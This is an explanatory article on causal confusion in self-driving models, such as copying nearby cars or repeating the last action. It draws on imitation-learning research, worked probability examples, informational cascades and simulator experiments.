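# Driving models that rely on unreliable cues, such as copying nearby cars, and what this means for safety

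## What it means for a driving model to rely on the wrong cue

A driving model is a program, now usually a neural network, that turns a car's sensor data into a path for the car to follow, or directly into steering and braking. Many driving models learn at least partly from recordings of human drivers. A model can learn from these recordings to act on a cue that usually accompanies the right action but does not justify it. The standard example is the speed of the car in the next lane. Neighbouring cars mostly speed up and slow down together, so a model that matches its neighbour's speed will look competent for a long time.

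*Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) compares three situations in which our car could copy the car in the next lane. In the first, our car approaches a red light and the other car drives straight through it. Our car must still stop. In the second, our car approaches a crosswalk that looks empty, and the other car brakes. Its driver may have seen a pedestrian whom our car cannot see, so our car should brake too. In the third, the other car slows down to turn left. If our car is going straight, it has no reason to slow down too, and doing so suddenly risks a collision from behind.

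A model that never uses the neighbouring car's speed responds correctly to the red light but loses its only warning at the crosswalk. If it always uses that speed, it has the warning but may follow a reckless driver into a junction.

A cue, which machine-learning papers call a feature, is any property of the input that a model's output can depend on, such as the colour of a signal or the speed of the next car. A context is a type of situation, such as a crosswalk or a signal-controlled junction, that determines which cues the model should use. A spurious cue is correlated with the right answer in the training data but should not determine the answer in the current situation. Ghosal and colleagues model each context as a separate source of examples. They formally define a cue as spurious in a context if the best possible predictor for that context would give the same output whatever the cue's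 value. They use the term "contextual reliability" for good performance in every context when different contexts require different cues.

How much a neighbouring car's braking tells us depends on whether our car can see the reason for it. At both the junction and the crosswalk, the neighbour's braking and our own correct action have a common cause, the red light in one case and the pedestrian in the other. Once our car has read the signal at the junction, the neighbour's braking usually adds little. At the crosswalk, the pedestrian is out of our car's sight, so the neighbour's braking is the only evidence that someone is there. The braking can still be informative when our car can see the signal, since a neighbour who brakes hard at a green light may have spotted someone crossing late.

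### Learning from recorded driving

Imitation learning, or behaviour cloning, trains a model to reproduce the actions of an expert, here usually a human driver. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes the basic procedure. A recording of the driver pairs the observation *X<sub>t</sub>* at each moment *t*, such as a camera image, with the driver's action *A<sub>t</sub>*, such as pressing the brake. Training adjusts the network until its output for each *X<sub>t</sub>* is as close as possible to *A<sub>t</sub>*. On the road, the car does whatever the network outputs.

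These pairs don't include the driver's reason for acting. Some parts of the image caused the driver to brake and others just happened to be there, and the training procedure has no label to distinguish them. In an invented example, the human driver and the car in the next lane did the same thing in 990 of 1,000 recorded approaches to a traffic light. A model that copies the other car and ignores the light would match the driver in 99% of them. It would also score about 99% on recordings that the engineers kept back for testing, because the two cars do the same thing about as often there.

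The resulting fault is called causal confusion, which means that the learned policy acts on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of on what caused it. The cue may even be an effect of the action, as in the example by de Haan and colleagues of a model that brakes only when the brake light on the dashboard is lit. It can also be scenery. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns to slow down near a particular building because drivers in the recordings often slowed down there. The paper treats an object as spurious when the plan depends on it although it cannot physically affect the car's path. This definition works for a building but less well for the car in the next lane, which our car should ignore at the red light and heed at the crosswalk, even though it may be equally clear of our path in both places.

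Reliance also comes in degrees. A model may read the traffic light quite well and still brake half a second late because the car beside it has not braked yet. Guo and colleagues measure this by removing one object from the model's internal representation of the scene and having the model plan again. They use the distance between the two planned paths as the measure of the model's reliance on that object.

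Causal confusion can stay hidden as long as the cue and the right action occur together. They stop doing so under distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model trained on and those it meets in use. Some of the shift comes from the surroundings, as when a car moves to a city where drivers run red lights more often than they did in the recordings. The model's own actions cause the rest. De Haan and colleagues stress that the human's actions determined what the camera captured next in the recordings, whereas the model's actions determine it on the road. Human drivers rarely let a car drift half a metre towards the kerb, so a model that drifts that far has hardly any training examples of the resulting view.

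### Two ways to test a model

In an open-loop test, engineers show the model moments from a recording of a human driving and compare the path it plans with the path the human took. The model's plan has no effect on what it sees next. In a closed-loop test, the model drives the car, usually in a simulator, and its actions change what it sees next. If the model brakes late for a red light, the next frame of an open-loop test still shows the car where the human stopped it, while in a closed-loop test the car has entered the junction.

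The meaning of "open-loop" varies slightly between sources. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses the term for simulations that replay recorded traffic, and compares them to stepping into a video in which the other cars don't react to what you do.

Tests on recorded driving and tests of actual driving can rank models in opposite orders. De Haan and colleagues reprint a result from an earlier study by Wang and co-workers, who trained two models with the same architecture to drive in the video game GTA V. One of them also received the car's own past positions. That model predicted the held-out recordings better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99, but drove worse, with 6.5 collisions against 3.4 and 2.9 interventions against 1.3. The spreads are wide, plus or minus 5.7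 on the 6.5 collisions, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. De Haan and colleagues interpret the result as causal confusion, since the past positions show what the driver was just doing, which is usually what the driver does next.

For the same reason, a good open-loop score is weak evidence that a model uses the right cues. Guo and colleagues point out that the usual scores depend mainly on ego status (the car's own speed, acceleration and steering) and hardly change when researchers remove the model's view of the road. A closed-loop test can provide better evidence, but only if it includes a situation where relying on the wrong cue leads to the wrong action. For example, a simulator in which every neighbouring car obeys the signals will not expose a model that copies its neighbours.

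### Three faults that look alike from the pavement

Suppose a driverless car enters a junction on red just after the car beside it does. It may have copied the other car, but two other faults would look the same to a bystander.

The car may have failed to detect the red light, for example because low sun washed out the camera image. This is a failure of perception, and it can happen without any influence from the neighbouring car.

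A driving model relies on the wrong cue only when it detects the signal but acts on something else, as when the software registers a red light but the plan still follows a neighbouring car.

The car may also have proceeded because it correctly followed an engineer's faulty rule, an outdated map or a remote helper's wrong answer.

Telling these apart requires access to the car's log and software, which bystanders lack. An engineer can check the log to see whether the software registered the red light, then rerun the same moment with the neighbouring car deleted. If the plan changes from going to stopping, the model was relying on the neighbouring car. If the plan stays the same, an instruction is the more likely explanation. The faults can also occur together. When glare hides the signal, the behaviour of other cars is reasonable evidence about its colour, so a model that relies on them at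 that moment may be making the best use of the information it has.

A driving model can appear to copy nearby cars when it may have acted for another reason. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an unoccupied Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. Several human drivers passed the bus, and then the Waymo car passed it too, with the bus's stop arms still out. Before moving off, the car had sent a remote helper a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the helper wrongly answered "No". That answer is the obvious explanation, but the investigators have not yet determined a probable cause, and the published account does not reveal whether the passing cars also influenced the software's decision.

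### Where a copied cue could enter, and what could stop it

Older driving systems divide the work among separate modules. Perception finds objects and signals, prediction estimates where other road users will go, and planning chooses a path, with hand-written rules governing much of what happens between these steps. An end-to-end planner replaces most of this with one trained network that turns sensor input into a planned path. The large operators now combine the two designs to different degrees, and nearly all public information about their systems comes from the companies themselves.

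Tesla's approach is close to the end-to-end extreme. In a post reproduced in wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI work, describes a single network that takes in camera images, the car's speed and other motion data, sound, maps and the route, and outputs steering and acceleration. Its training uses human driving data, which he considers an advantage because human judgement, such as when to swerve round a puddle, is hard to write down as rules. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes him as saying that during training "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". Gradients are the corrections that adjust a network, so the data, rather than a fixed interface between modules, determines which details of the scene affect the steering.

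A copied cue can also enter there. Elluswamy acknowledges that the network has to reduce roughly two billion pieces of input to two outputs, and that it is extremely hard to learn the true causes without picking up spurious correlations. He also acknowledges that good open-loop predictions may not mean good driving. Tesla's response is to use a very large, carefully filtered supply of data and closed-loop tests in a learned simulator. More data helps if it contains enough cases in which the nearby car was wrong, but another million ordinary junctions would only reinforce the habit of copying it.

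Waymo also uses large learned models but checks their output. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes one component that fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data, and a slower vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle. Both feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path. Because the decoder does both, it could learn to copy nearby cars. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, also lists "ADV history" among the inputs. This is presumably the car's own recent motion, the kind of information that made the video-game driver worse. Waymo's training is not pure imitation, however. The company says it once relied heavily on manual driving data but now has far more driverless mileage. It also trains the model in simulation with rewards and penalties. A penalty for running red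 lights trains the model to respond to the light itself more directly than imitation alone does.

A separate validation layer then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. It should catch a plan to follow a neighbouring car through a red light, provided it has identified the light's colour correctly. Waymo calls the layer independent, but in its 2025 description the world decoder produces both the path and "signals for trajectory validation", so a decoder error might affect both. At the crosswalk, the path hits nothing that the sensors have detected, so the layer has no obvious reason to reject it unless engineers have written a rule about cars that stop at crossings.

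Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads onboard software at Waymo, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that rivals' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks because even the best models still hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, and neither Waymo nor those rivals have published a test of how much their planners depend on neighbouring cars.

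Maps can also help by supplying context. Waymo treats its detailed maps as one more input, which provides prior information about the road. If a map marks a crosswalk, the model can treat a nearby car's braking there as a meaningful cue, but only if it has learned to use the map that way.

Remote human helpers are the last layer of defence, but they protect poorly against copying. They respond only when the car requests help, and a model that confidently follows its neighbour would not send a request. They are also too slow to prevent a collision. In its February 2026 letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said that the average wait for an answer is a matter of seconds and that the requests are not meant for avoiding collisions. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) gives about 70 helpers on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43.

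Companies differ in what they let remote helpers do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Edward J. Markey that its staff can only offer information and advice, which the truck follows if it finds a safe way to do so. Waymo's cars can also reject a suggestion. Tesla wrote that its remote staff can take direct control as a last resort, starting at 2 mph or less and never going above 10 mph. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Markey's office on these inquiries, found that all seven companies it asked use remote helpers and that all refused to disclose how often the helpers step in.

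## Theory: why training favours such cues and why no fixed list of good cues exists

Training minimises the average error over all recorded examples, weighting each one equally. A type of situation that makes up 1% of the recordings can therefore add at most one percentage point to the error rate, however dangerous a mistake there would be.

### Average error and the easy cue

In the invented recordings of 1,000 approaches to a traffic light, a model that copies the car in the next lane is wrong in only ten, or 1%. To do better, the model has to read the light, which is small in the image and may control another lane. A half-trained model might read the light correctly in only 97% of approaches, so copying would still give a lower average error. Training also makes larger corrections for larger errors, so once the model gets the 990 easy approaches right by copying, only the other ten push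 it towards reading the light.

Training favours an unreliable cue even more strongly when the cue is the driver's own last action. A policy that predicts its next action from its previous one, instead of from the road, has what researchers call the copycat problem. Suppose a driver brakes once a minute for three seconds, and a model repeats whatever the driver did one frame earlier. The model is wrong twice a minute, when the braking starts and when it ends. That is 2 errors in 120 frames (1.7%) at two frames a second, and 2 in 1,200 (0.17%) at 20 frames a second. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) notes that the problem gets worse at higher frame rates. Although the error rate is low, the model misses the only two frames in which the driver changed anything, and a car that always repeats its last action never starts to brake.

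A toy problem in the same paper shows that a model can miss the right cue even when the right rule is simple. The input has one bit for an obstacle, one bit for whether the brake was on in the previous step, and three channels of random noise. The correct policy is to brake whenever there is an obstacle. Obstacles last for several steps, so the brake bit usually agrees with the correct action. Yue and colleagues measure which bit a trained network relies on by taking its log-probability of braking when only the obstacle bit is on and subtracting its log-probability of braking when only the brake bit is on.

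A linear network, which only adds up weighted inputs, can represent the correct policy, but when Yue and colleagues trained one from random starting weights, it made no progress towards that policy. Networks with non-linear layers learned the policy approximately, and deeper ones did so sooner. All the networks trained on the same kind of data, which contained only correct behaviour, so the different results came from the networks' design.

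In the toy problem, the input at least includes the obstacle. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the brake-light example as hidden confounding, where something outside the model's input causes both the cue and the action. Here, a hazard on the road makes the driver brake, which turns on the light. A better-trained model could learn to respond to the hazard if it is visible in the camera image. Otherwise, the light may be the best predictor in the data, and reducing the training error further will only make the model rely more on the light.

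### A goal that covers every context

Ghosal and colleagues replace the average with a stricter goal. In their formal model, nature first picks a context *c* and then draws an input *x* and a correct answer *y* from that context's own distribution. Each context can also contain subpopulations *k*, such as normal traffic and a slowdown after an accident. The quantity to minimise is

ConErr(θ) = max over *k* and *c* of E[ ℓ( f(*x*; θ), *y* ) ], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from P<sub>k,c</sub>.

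Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, f for its output and ℓ for the penalty for a wrong output. E is the average penalty within one combination of subpopulation and context, and the maximum is the average for the worst combination. By this measure, a model that is right 99.9% of the time at junctions and 60% of the time at crosswalks has an error of 40%, even if crosswalks are only 1% of its driving.

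This goal ignores how often a context occurs and, unless ℓ includes it, how much harm an error does there, so a rare and harmless context can determine the whole design. A safety engineer might prefer to minimise expected harm, which weights the harm in each context by how often that context occurs. But this requires estimating how often each context occurs where the car will drive, and the estimate can become wrong when a fleet moves to a new city.

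The goal also covers only contexts that appear in the training data. Ghosal and colleagues explicitly leave aside extrapolation to new ones.

### A worked example

The paper analyses a small case with two contexts, one common and one rare. The correct answer *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, which we can read as "go" and "stop". The paper leaves the cues abstract. In driving terms, one could be our car's own view of the road and the other the behaviour of the neighbouring car. With one-dimensional cues, a mean of 1, σ = 1 and γ = 0.25, they behave like this:

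- The road cue equals *y* plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, in both contexts.
- The neighbour cue in the common context equals *y* plus noise with a standard deviation of only 0.5, so it is the more precise of the two.
- The neighbour cue in the rare context equals −*y* plus noise with a standard deviation of 2. It now tends to point the wrong way.

A linear model multiplies the road cue by a weight *r* and the neighbour cue by a weight *n*, adds the results, and goes if the sum is positive. Lemma B.2 of the paper gives its accuracy. Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*:

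Common context: Φ( (*r* + *n*) / √(*r*² + γ*n*²) )

Rare context: Φ( (*r* − *n*) / √(*r*² + *n*²/γ) )

The best weights for the common context are *r* = 0.25 and *n* = 1, because the neighbour cue has a quarter of the noise variance and so should get four times the weight. The first formula gives Φ(1.25 / 0.559) = Φ(2.236), or 98.7%. In the rare context, the same weights give Φ(−0.75 / 2.016) = Φ(−0.372), or 35.5%, which is worse than chance.

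| Model | Common context | Rare context | Average at a 95:5 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans on the neighbour (*r* = 0.25, *n* = 1) | 98.7% | 35.5% | 95.6% |
| Ignores the neighbour (*r* = 1, *n* = 0) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Uses the neighbour only in the common context | 98.7% | 84.1% | 98.0% |

An engineer who sees only the last column would choose the model that relies on the neighbour over the one that ignores it. For these two models, this holds whenever the common context makes up more than about 77% of the data.

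According to Ghosal and colleagues, ordinary training gets closer to the weights 0.25 and 1 as the rare context's share of the data shrinks to zero. At a 95:5 mix, the rare cases still have a little influence. The weights with the highest average accuracy are then about 0.32 and 1, and they raise accuracy in the rare context only to about 37%.

How much accuracy the model loses depends on how much the neighbour cue changes between contexts. If the cue still pointed the right way in the rare context, but with the larger noise, the leaning model would score 73% there. It would score 55% if the cue became pure noise, and it falls to 35.5% only because the cue reverses. Real neighbours probably cover this whole range, from a driver who is a bit slow to react to one who runs the light.

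Experiments in simulated mazes fit this pattern. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), agents learned to navigate from demonstrations while one input, a compass, was a misleading proxy that the experimenters corrupted to varying degrees. With weak corruption on a medium-sized maze, methods that used the compass did about as well as methods that excluded it, and one did better (80.5% against 76.6%). On a large maze at 15% corruption, the best method that used the compass reached only 21.2%, against 51.8% for one that excluded it. The paper attributes this to small errors at each step compounding over a longer route. The accuracy formulas above omit this effect because they describe single decisions. A car makes a long series of decisions, so a mild dependence on its neighbour could harm its driving more than the formulas predict.

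The third row of the table assumes that the model always recognises the context. In the paper, a separate, noisy cue indicates the context. If the noise means the model recognises the context only 84% of the time, its accuracy drops to about 96% in the common context and 76% in the rare one. In the rare context, that is still far better than relying on the neighbour everywhere, but worse than ignoring the neighbour.

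The 84.1% in that row also assumes that the model drops the neighbour cue completely in the rare context. The paper proves a much weaker guarantee for its own training method, about 55% with these numbers, even if the model recognises the context perfectly. This is because the theorem's formula removes the neighbour cue's signal but keeps its noise, as if the model had replaced the cue with random values instead of zero.

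The linear model is the most obvious simplification, since a linear rule cannot use a cue in one context and ignore it in another. Ghosal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a neural network that had one hidden layer of 512 units, which can represent a rule that works in both contexts. Methods that forced the network to ignore the neighbour still failed, and so did ordinary training on a limited number of examples.

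### Why three standard remedies fail

If engineers suspect that a cue is unreliable, they can train the model to give the same output whatever the cue's value. In the example, this produces the model that ignores the neighbour, which is safe from reversals but loses 14.6 percentage points of accuracy in 95% of cases. Such methods need a single list of cues to ignore in every context. If every cue matters in some context, the list is empty and, as Ghosal and colleagues point out, the method becomes ordinary training.

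Robust optimisation avoids the need for a list of good cues by minimising the error of the worst group instead of the average error. But the engineers have to define the groups, and they may choose the wrong ones. Suppose they label each recording as day or night, and both groups contain the same 95:5 mix of contexts. The leaning model scores 95.6% in each group, so its worst-group score doesn't reveal that it scores only 35.5% in the rarer context.

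Labelling the contexts is of limited help. Any positive weight on the neighbour cue lowers accuracy in the rare context, and any negative weight lowers it in the common one, so a linear model that minimises its worst-context error gives the cue zero weight and scores 84.1% in both. A neural network could in principle switch between cues, but Ghosal and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem. The network has to recognise the context before it can learn which cue to use, but the contexts differ in its training only in which cues work. It can also memorise the rare examples if there are few of them.

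Training a separate model for each context removes the conflict but wastes data, because the model for the rare context learns nothing from the common one, even about the road cue, which works in both. The paper shows that the upper bound on that model's generalisation error (the gap between its error in training and on new cases) is larger by a factor of about 1/√(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the common context. At a 95:5 mix, the factor is about 4.5. This factor compares theoretical bounds, so the real increase in error could be smaller. The paper instead proposes training one model to predict which cues matter in each case and another to rely only on those.

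A third remedy is to collect more examples wherever the model's uncertainty is high. This works only if its uncertainty is high in the cases it gets wrong. Ghosal and colleagues found in experiments that uncertainty is often not high in those cases when different contexts call for different cues, though they offer only a hypothesis about why.

The worked example suggests one reason. Suppose the leaning model calculates its confidence as if every case were common. The neighbour cue takes more extreme values in the rare context, and the model counts these as strong evidence. As a result, it is wrong with more than 99% confidence in about 53% of rare cases. If engineers collected every case with a confidence below 99%, they would pick up about 21% of the rare cases and 11% of the common ones. Rare cases would make up about 9% of the new data, compared with 5% before, but the engineers would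 still miss most of the confident errors.

### How much a neighbour's braking reveals

A cue's value in a given context also follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that there is a hidden pedestrian when the neighbouring car brakes. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

At a crosswalk, let there be a 1% chance that a pedestrian is hidden from our car. The neighbour brakes 90% of the time if a pedestrian is there and 5% of the time if not. The probability of a pedestrian, given that the neighbour brakes, is

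(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%.

Now move both cars to the middle of a block, where the chance of a hidden pedestrian is 0.01%. Drivers there brake more often for other reasons, such as a parking space, so the neighbour brakes 10% of the time with no pedestrian. The probability becomes

(0.0001 × 0.90) / (0.0001 × 0.90 + 0.9999 × 0.10) ≈ 0.09%.

The same braking leads to probabilities that differ by a factor of about 170, mostly because the starting probabilities differ by a factor of 100. The braking is only twice as informative at the crosswalk. If our car should slow down whenever the risk exceeds 2%, it should respond to the neighbour's braking by slowing down at the crosswalk but not in the middle of the block. A model that attaches one fixed meaning to the braking will get at least one of these cases wrong.

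The calculation assumes that our car cannot see the pedestrian. If it has a clear view of the crosswalk and its sensors miss only 1% of visible pedestrians, seeing no one cuts the chance that a pedestrian is there from 1% to about 0.01%. The neighbour's braking then raises that chance only to about 0.2%. Even this increase depends on the neighbour having some information that our car lacks.

### Neighbours that run the same software or copy each other

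Two cars with the same software still see the street from different positions, so one can warn the other about a pedestrian behind a van. But they fail to recognise the same things, and this matters most when the neighbour does not brake. In the crosswalk example, a neighbour that drives on lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.1%, because it would have braked for a pedestrian 90% of the time. Now suppose both cars run a network that fails to recognise people in a certain kind of costume. When our car has missed such a person, the neighbour will probably miss them too. If it brakes in only 10% of such cases, the risk only falls to about 0.95% when it drives on. A model that learned from recordings of human neighbours would still treat the risk as about 0.1%.

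A different error occurs when the neighbour is itself copying another car, because the behaviour of both cars then depends on what one of them observed. If the neighbour at the crosswalk also brakes whenever the car ahead of it does, it might brake in 30% of cases with no pedestrian instead of 5%. The probability that a pedestrian is present when it brakes then falls from 15% to about 3%.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) modelled people who decide one after another. Each person has some private information and can see what earlier people chose, but not what they knew. The economists showed that after a certain point everyone can rationally ignore their own information and follow the crowd, which they called an informational cascade.

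In a simple example, a line of cars reaches a flooded lane that has a 50% chance of being passable. Each car's own sensors are right about the lane 70% of the time, and each car can see what the cars ahead did. If the first two drive in, the third should follow even if its sensors indicate that the lane is impassable, because two judgements outweigh one. The third car would therefore drive in whatever its sensors showed, so its choice gives the fourth car no new information. The same holds for every later car.

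If each car follows its own sensors when the evidence is equal on both sides, the line will settle on the wrong choice about 16% of the time, compared with a 30% error rate for a single car. But a hundred cars in a row are no more reliable than the two that started the cascade, whereas a majority vote of a hundred independent readings would almost never be wrong. A model that treats each nearby car as independent evidence will therefore greatly overestimate the support for the line's choice.

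Real traffic differs from this model in ways that could make cascades weaker. Drivers can do more than go or stop, and one who creeps into the water shows doubt. Cascades are also fragile in the economists' model, because everyone knows how little information they rest on, so a single driver who stops and is clearly better informed can reverse them. But a driving model that has learned from recordings to copy other cars does not reason this way, and may follow the line anyway.

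### Whether more data would solve the problem

In 2022, AI safety researchers who doubted that larger models and datasets would cure causal confusion argued that diverse data is not enough when a cue's meaning depends on circumstances the model cannot observe. In a driving example with invented numbers, a neighbouring car's braking means that our car should brake too in 80% of cases near schools and 10% elsewhere, but the model's input does not show which streets are near schools. In the training towns, half of all neighbours' braking happens near schools, so the model learns that braking in response is right 45% of the time. In a new town where only a tenth of neighbours' braking happens near schools, the correct figure is 17%.

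More recordings from the training towns only make the 45% estimate more precise. If the engineers add an equal number of braking events from the new town, the model learns 31%, which is wrong in both places. To correct the estimate, they must match the training mix to the town where the car will drive, label the towns, or let the model observe schools. The sceptics expected the model's own actions to create further unfamiliar situations, and left open whether more training while it drives would fix the model.

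Critics replied that a large network can infer a circumstance that nobody labelled. Near a school there are usually warning signs and children on the pavement, and a network that learns to combine these has in effect observed the missing variable. Some also argued that training should discard shallow patterns as models and datasets grow. A pattern such as "brake when the neighbour brakes" needs many exceptions to fit varied data, while the true causes of braking explain the same data more compactly.

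The sceptics answered that a network trained only on fixed recordings can guess at hidden variables but cannot check which guess is right without labels or a chance to intervene. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that networks can keep relying on a spurious cue even when the training data contains counterexamples, which is a problem even when no variables are hidden.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether the hidden circumstance leaves a trace in the input. Schools usually do, so the critics have the better argument there. A pedestrian behind a van may leave no trace except the neighbouring car's braking. In that case, no amount of data will let the model detect the pedestrian, and it can at most learn the correct probability for that kind of street. Such a trace corresponds to the cue that reveals the context in the worked example, and scale helps only as far as such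 a cue exists.

Yue and colleagues provide the most direct recent evidence that scale helps. They trained models to play more than 40 video games by imitating human players. Their scaling experiment used about 500 million frames, or about 7,000 hours of play recorded at 20 frames a second. They trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters on 6%, 12%, 25%, 50% and 100% of this data.

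The models received both the screen images and the player's past actions, so they were susceptible to the copycat problem. Leaving out the past actions would have prevented this, but play looked less human without them, because players tend to hold an action for many frames before changing it. Causal confusion was also pronounced when the models had little data and predicted actions without a separate decoding network.

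To measure how much a model depended on the images, they took a recorded sequence and gave each image a 50% chance of being replaced by one from a different scene in the same game. They left the past actions unchanged and measured how much the model's predictions shifted. This shift, which they call the causality score, was generally larger for larger models and larger datasets, except on the smallest dataset, which had about 30 million frames.

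The change would barely have shown in the average error. On the curve fitted for the largest model, test loss falls from about 1.15 with 30 million frames to about 1.13 with 500 million.

The score has weaknesses as a measure of causal understanding. It kept rising during training even after models had begun to overfit, and a model can depend on images because it has memorised them. At some points in training, a 600-million-parameter model scored higher with 30 million frames than with 500 million. Each model was therefore compared at the point where its test loss was lowest. The gains in actual play were also modest. In a simple hovercraft race, the largest model took 36.8 seconds a lap and the smallest 41.1, with spreads of 2.9 and 8.8 seconds over 16 runs each.

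On the project's web page, Yue and colleagues call scale a "practical, robust solution" to such problems in game-playing agents. In the paper, they suggest more cautiously that scaling up may be one approach. For driving, their result is mainly relevant to the copycat problem, because the score separates reliance on images from reliance on past actions. A model that looked only at the car in the next lane could still get a high score, since that car is part of the image. They replaced whole frames instead of single objects, so their test cannot expose such a model.

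## Experiments in toy worlds and driving simulators

In a toy world or driving simulator, researchers can change one cue, such as a nearby car's brake lights, and leave the rest of the scene alone. They can also let the model drive without hurting anyone if it crashes. When they plant the cue themselves, they know the right action and can check whether the model follows the cue instead.

### A queue at a traffic light

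In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test of copying nearby cars. Their Traffic-World is a small grid where an agent starts behind a row of other vehicles, passes a traffic light and drives on to a goal. An agent that had already learned the task supplied 7,000 recorded episodes. In most of them, the light stays green. In some, it is red and the agent waits behind the vehicle in front. Only a couple show the light turning red when the agent is at the front of the queue.

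An agent could do well on these recordings by following the vehicle in front and never learning what the light means. To test for this, Gupta and colleagues added a tile in the corner of the grid that imitates the leading vehicle's brake lights. The tile is yellow while that vehicle is stopped or blocked and grey otherwise. Stopping on yellow and driving on grey gives the right action on 98% of the data points.

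The agents learned by offline reinforcement learning, which differs from imitation learning in that the recordings contain rewards as well as actions. The agent estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring and takes the one with the highest estimate. Gupta and colleagues then tested it in four scenes, three of them rare in the recordings:

| Scene | Right action | What an agent that follows only the tile would do |
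|---|---|---|
| Empty road, green light, yellow tile | Drive | Wait for no reason |
| Empty road, red light, grey tile | Stop | Run the red light |
| Traffic ahead, light turns red as the agent reaches it | Stop at the light | Run the red light once the leader has moved off |
| Traffic ahead, light always green | Follow the queue | Follow the queue |

With the tile in view, the agent needed about four times as many training steps to reach the same solution as an agent without it. Since it did reach that solution, the recordings contained enough counterexamples, but engineers may stop training too early. In a maze task from the same study, the goal was in the top right corner in 6,000 recorded episodes and in a random place in 200. If the test mazes had followed the same mix, the agent's score would have levelled off after 10,000 to 20,000 steps. An engineer watching that score would have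 stopped training while the agent still tended to head for the corner.

Gupta and colleagues also changed how often the agent trained on each recorded moment. They trained three networks side by side and measured how much the networks disagreed about the value of an action. After one ordinary pass through the data, they trained the agent more often on moments with more disagreement. With this change, agents that could see the tile learned about as quickly as agents that couldn't. One kind of rare moment, when the tile is yellow but there is room to move up a space, ranked around the 98th percentile for disagreement, so the method found these moments without anyone labelling them.

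This seems to conflict with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that uncertainty is often low in the cases a model gets wrong. One difference is that the agent in Traffic-World can safely ignore the tile in every scene, because the grid also shows the light and the other vehicles. Traffic-World has no equivalent of the hidden pedestrian, so it tests only cases where copying is wrong.

### Printing the last action on the screen

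The same study tested a different cue in Enduro, an Atari racing game. Gupta and colleagues displayed the player's previous action on each image, which made the agents learn more slowly and play worse. Sampling the uncertain moments more often raised the best score by about 40%. Agents trained this way on 70% of the data beat agents trained on all of it with ordinary sampling, so changing how the existing data was sampled probably helped more than adding data with the same imbalance would have.

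The researchers chose Enduro because it showed the effect reliably. When they trained agents on 20 Atari games with and without the previous action shown, only "a select few" showed this confusion. An agent can therefore see a cue that predicts the right action well and not come to depend on it. The size of the effect in Enduro is little evidence of how common it is.

The idea of displaying the action came from de Haan and colleagues. Their dashboard brake light is a thought experiment comparing two otherwise identical models, one that receives an image of the windscreen and dashboard and one that receives the same image with the dashboard masked. In their actual experiments, they printed the previous action on the screen of three Atari games (Pong, Enduro and UpNDown). They also added it to the inputs of two control tasks, one with a car that has to climb out of a valley and one with a one-legged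 hopping robot.

All the networks learned to predict held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the prediction error and the score in play. Driving in GTA V showed the same pattern.

De Haan and colleagues then checked that the printed action was to blame. They trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, let it act with different subsets and looked for the subset that earned the most reward. In the valley and hopping tasks, the search took tens of trial runs to identify the inputs that had caused the expert's actions. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the printed action. The same search on a road could cause crashes, because the car would have to drive on the wrong cues in some trials.

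De Haan and colleagues found causal confusion in imitation-trained agents in all three of their games, but Gupta and colleagues found it in only a few of their 20. The studies used different training methods, and rewards may help an agent learn that repeating its last action doesn't work. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

### Traffic lights on an empty road

Driving models can also pick up cues that researchers did not plant. In *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents*, Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues (2024) examined Learning by Cheating, an imitation-trained model, in the widely used driving simulator CARLA. They noticed that its failures seemed to occur mainly when no other vehicles were around. It drove through red lights, or stopped and then failed to restart. Sometimes it stopped correctly but set off when the opposing traffic moved, while its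 own light was still red.

They also blurred parts of the camera image and measured how much the model's output changed. Just before a light turned green, the output depended mostly on irrelevant parts of the image, such as the base of the traffic light.

These observations fit a model that uses other cars in place of the signal, but they also fit one that is bad at reading signals. On a busy road, the other cars would reveal the light's colour and hide this weakness. The paper is a short abstract, mainly about training with drivers' gaze, and does not report the number of these failures. Researchers could separate the two explanations by replaying the same junctions with and without other cars and counting the red-light violations in each case.

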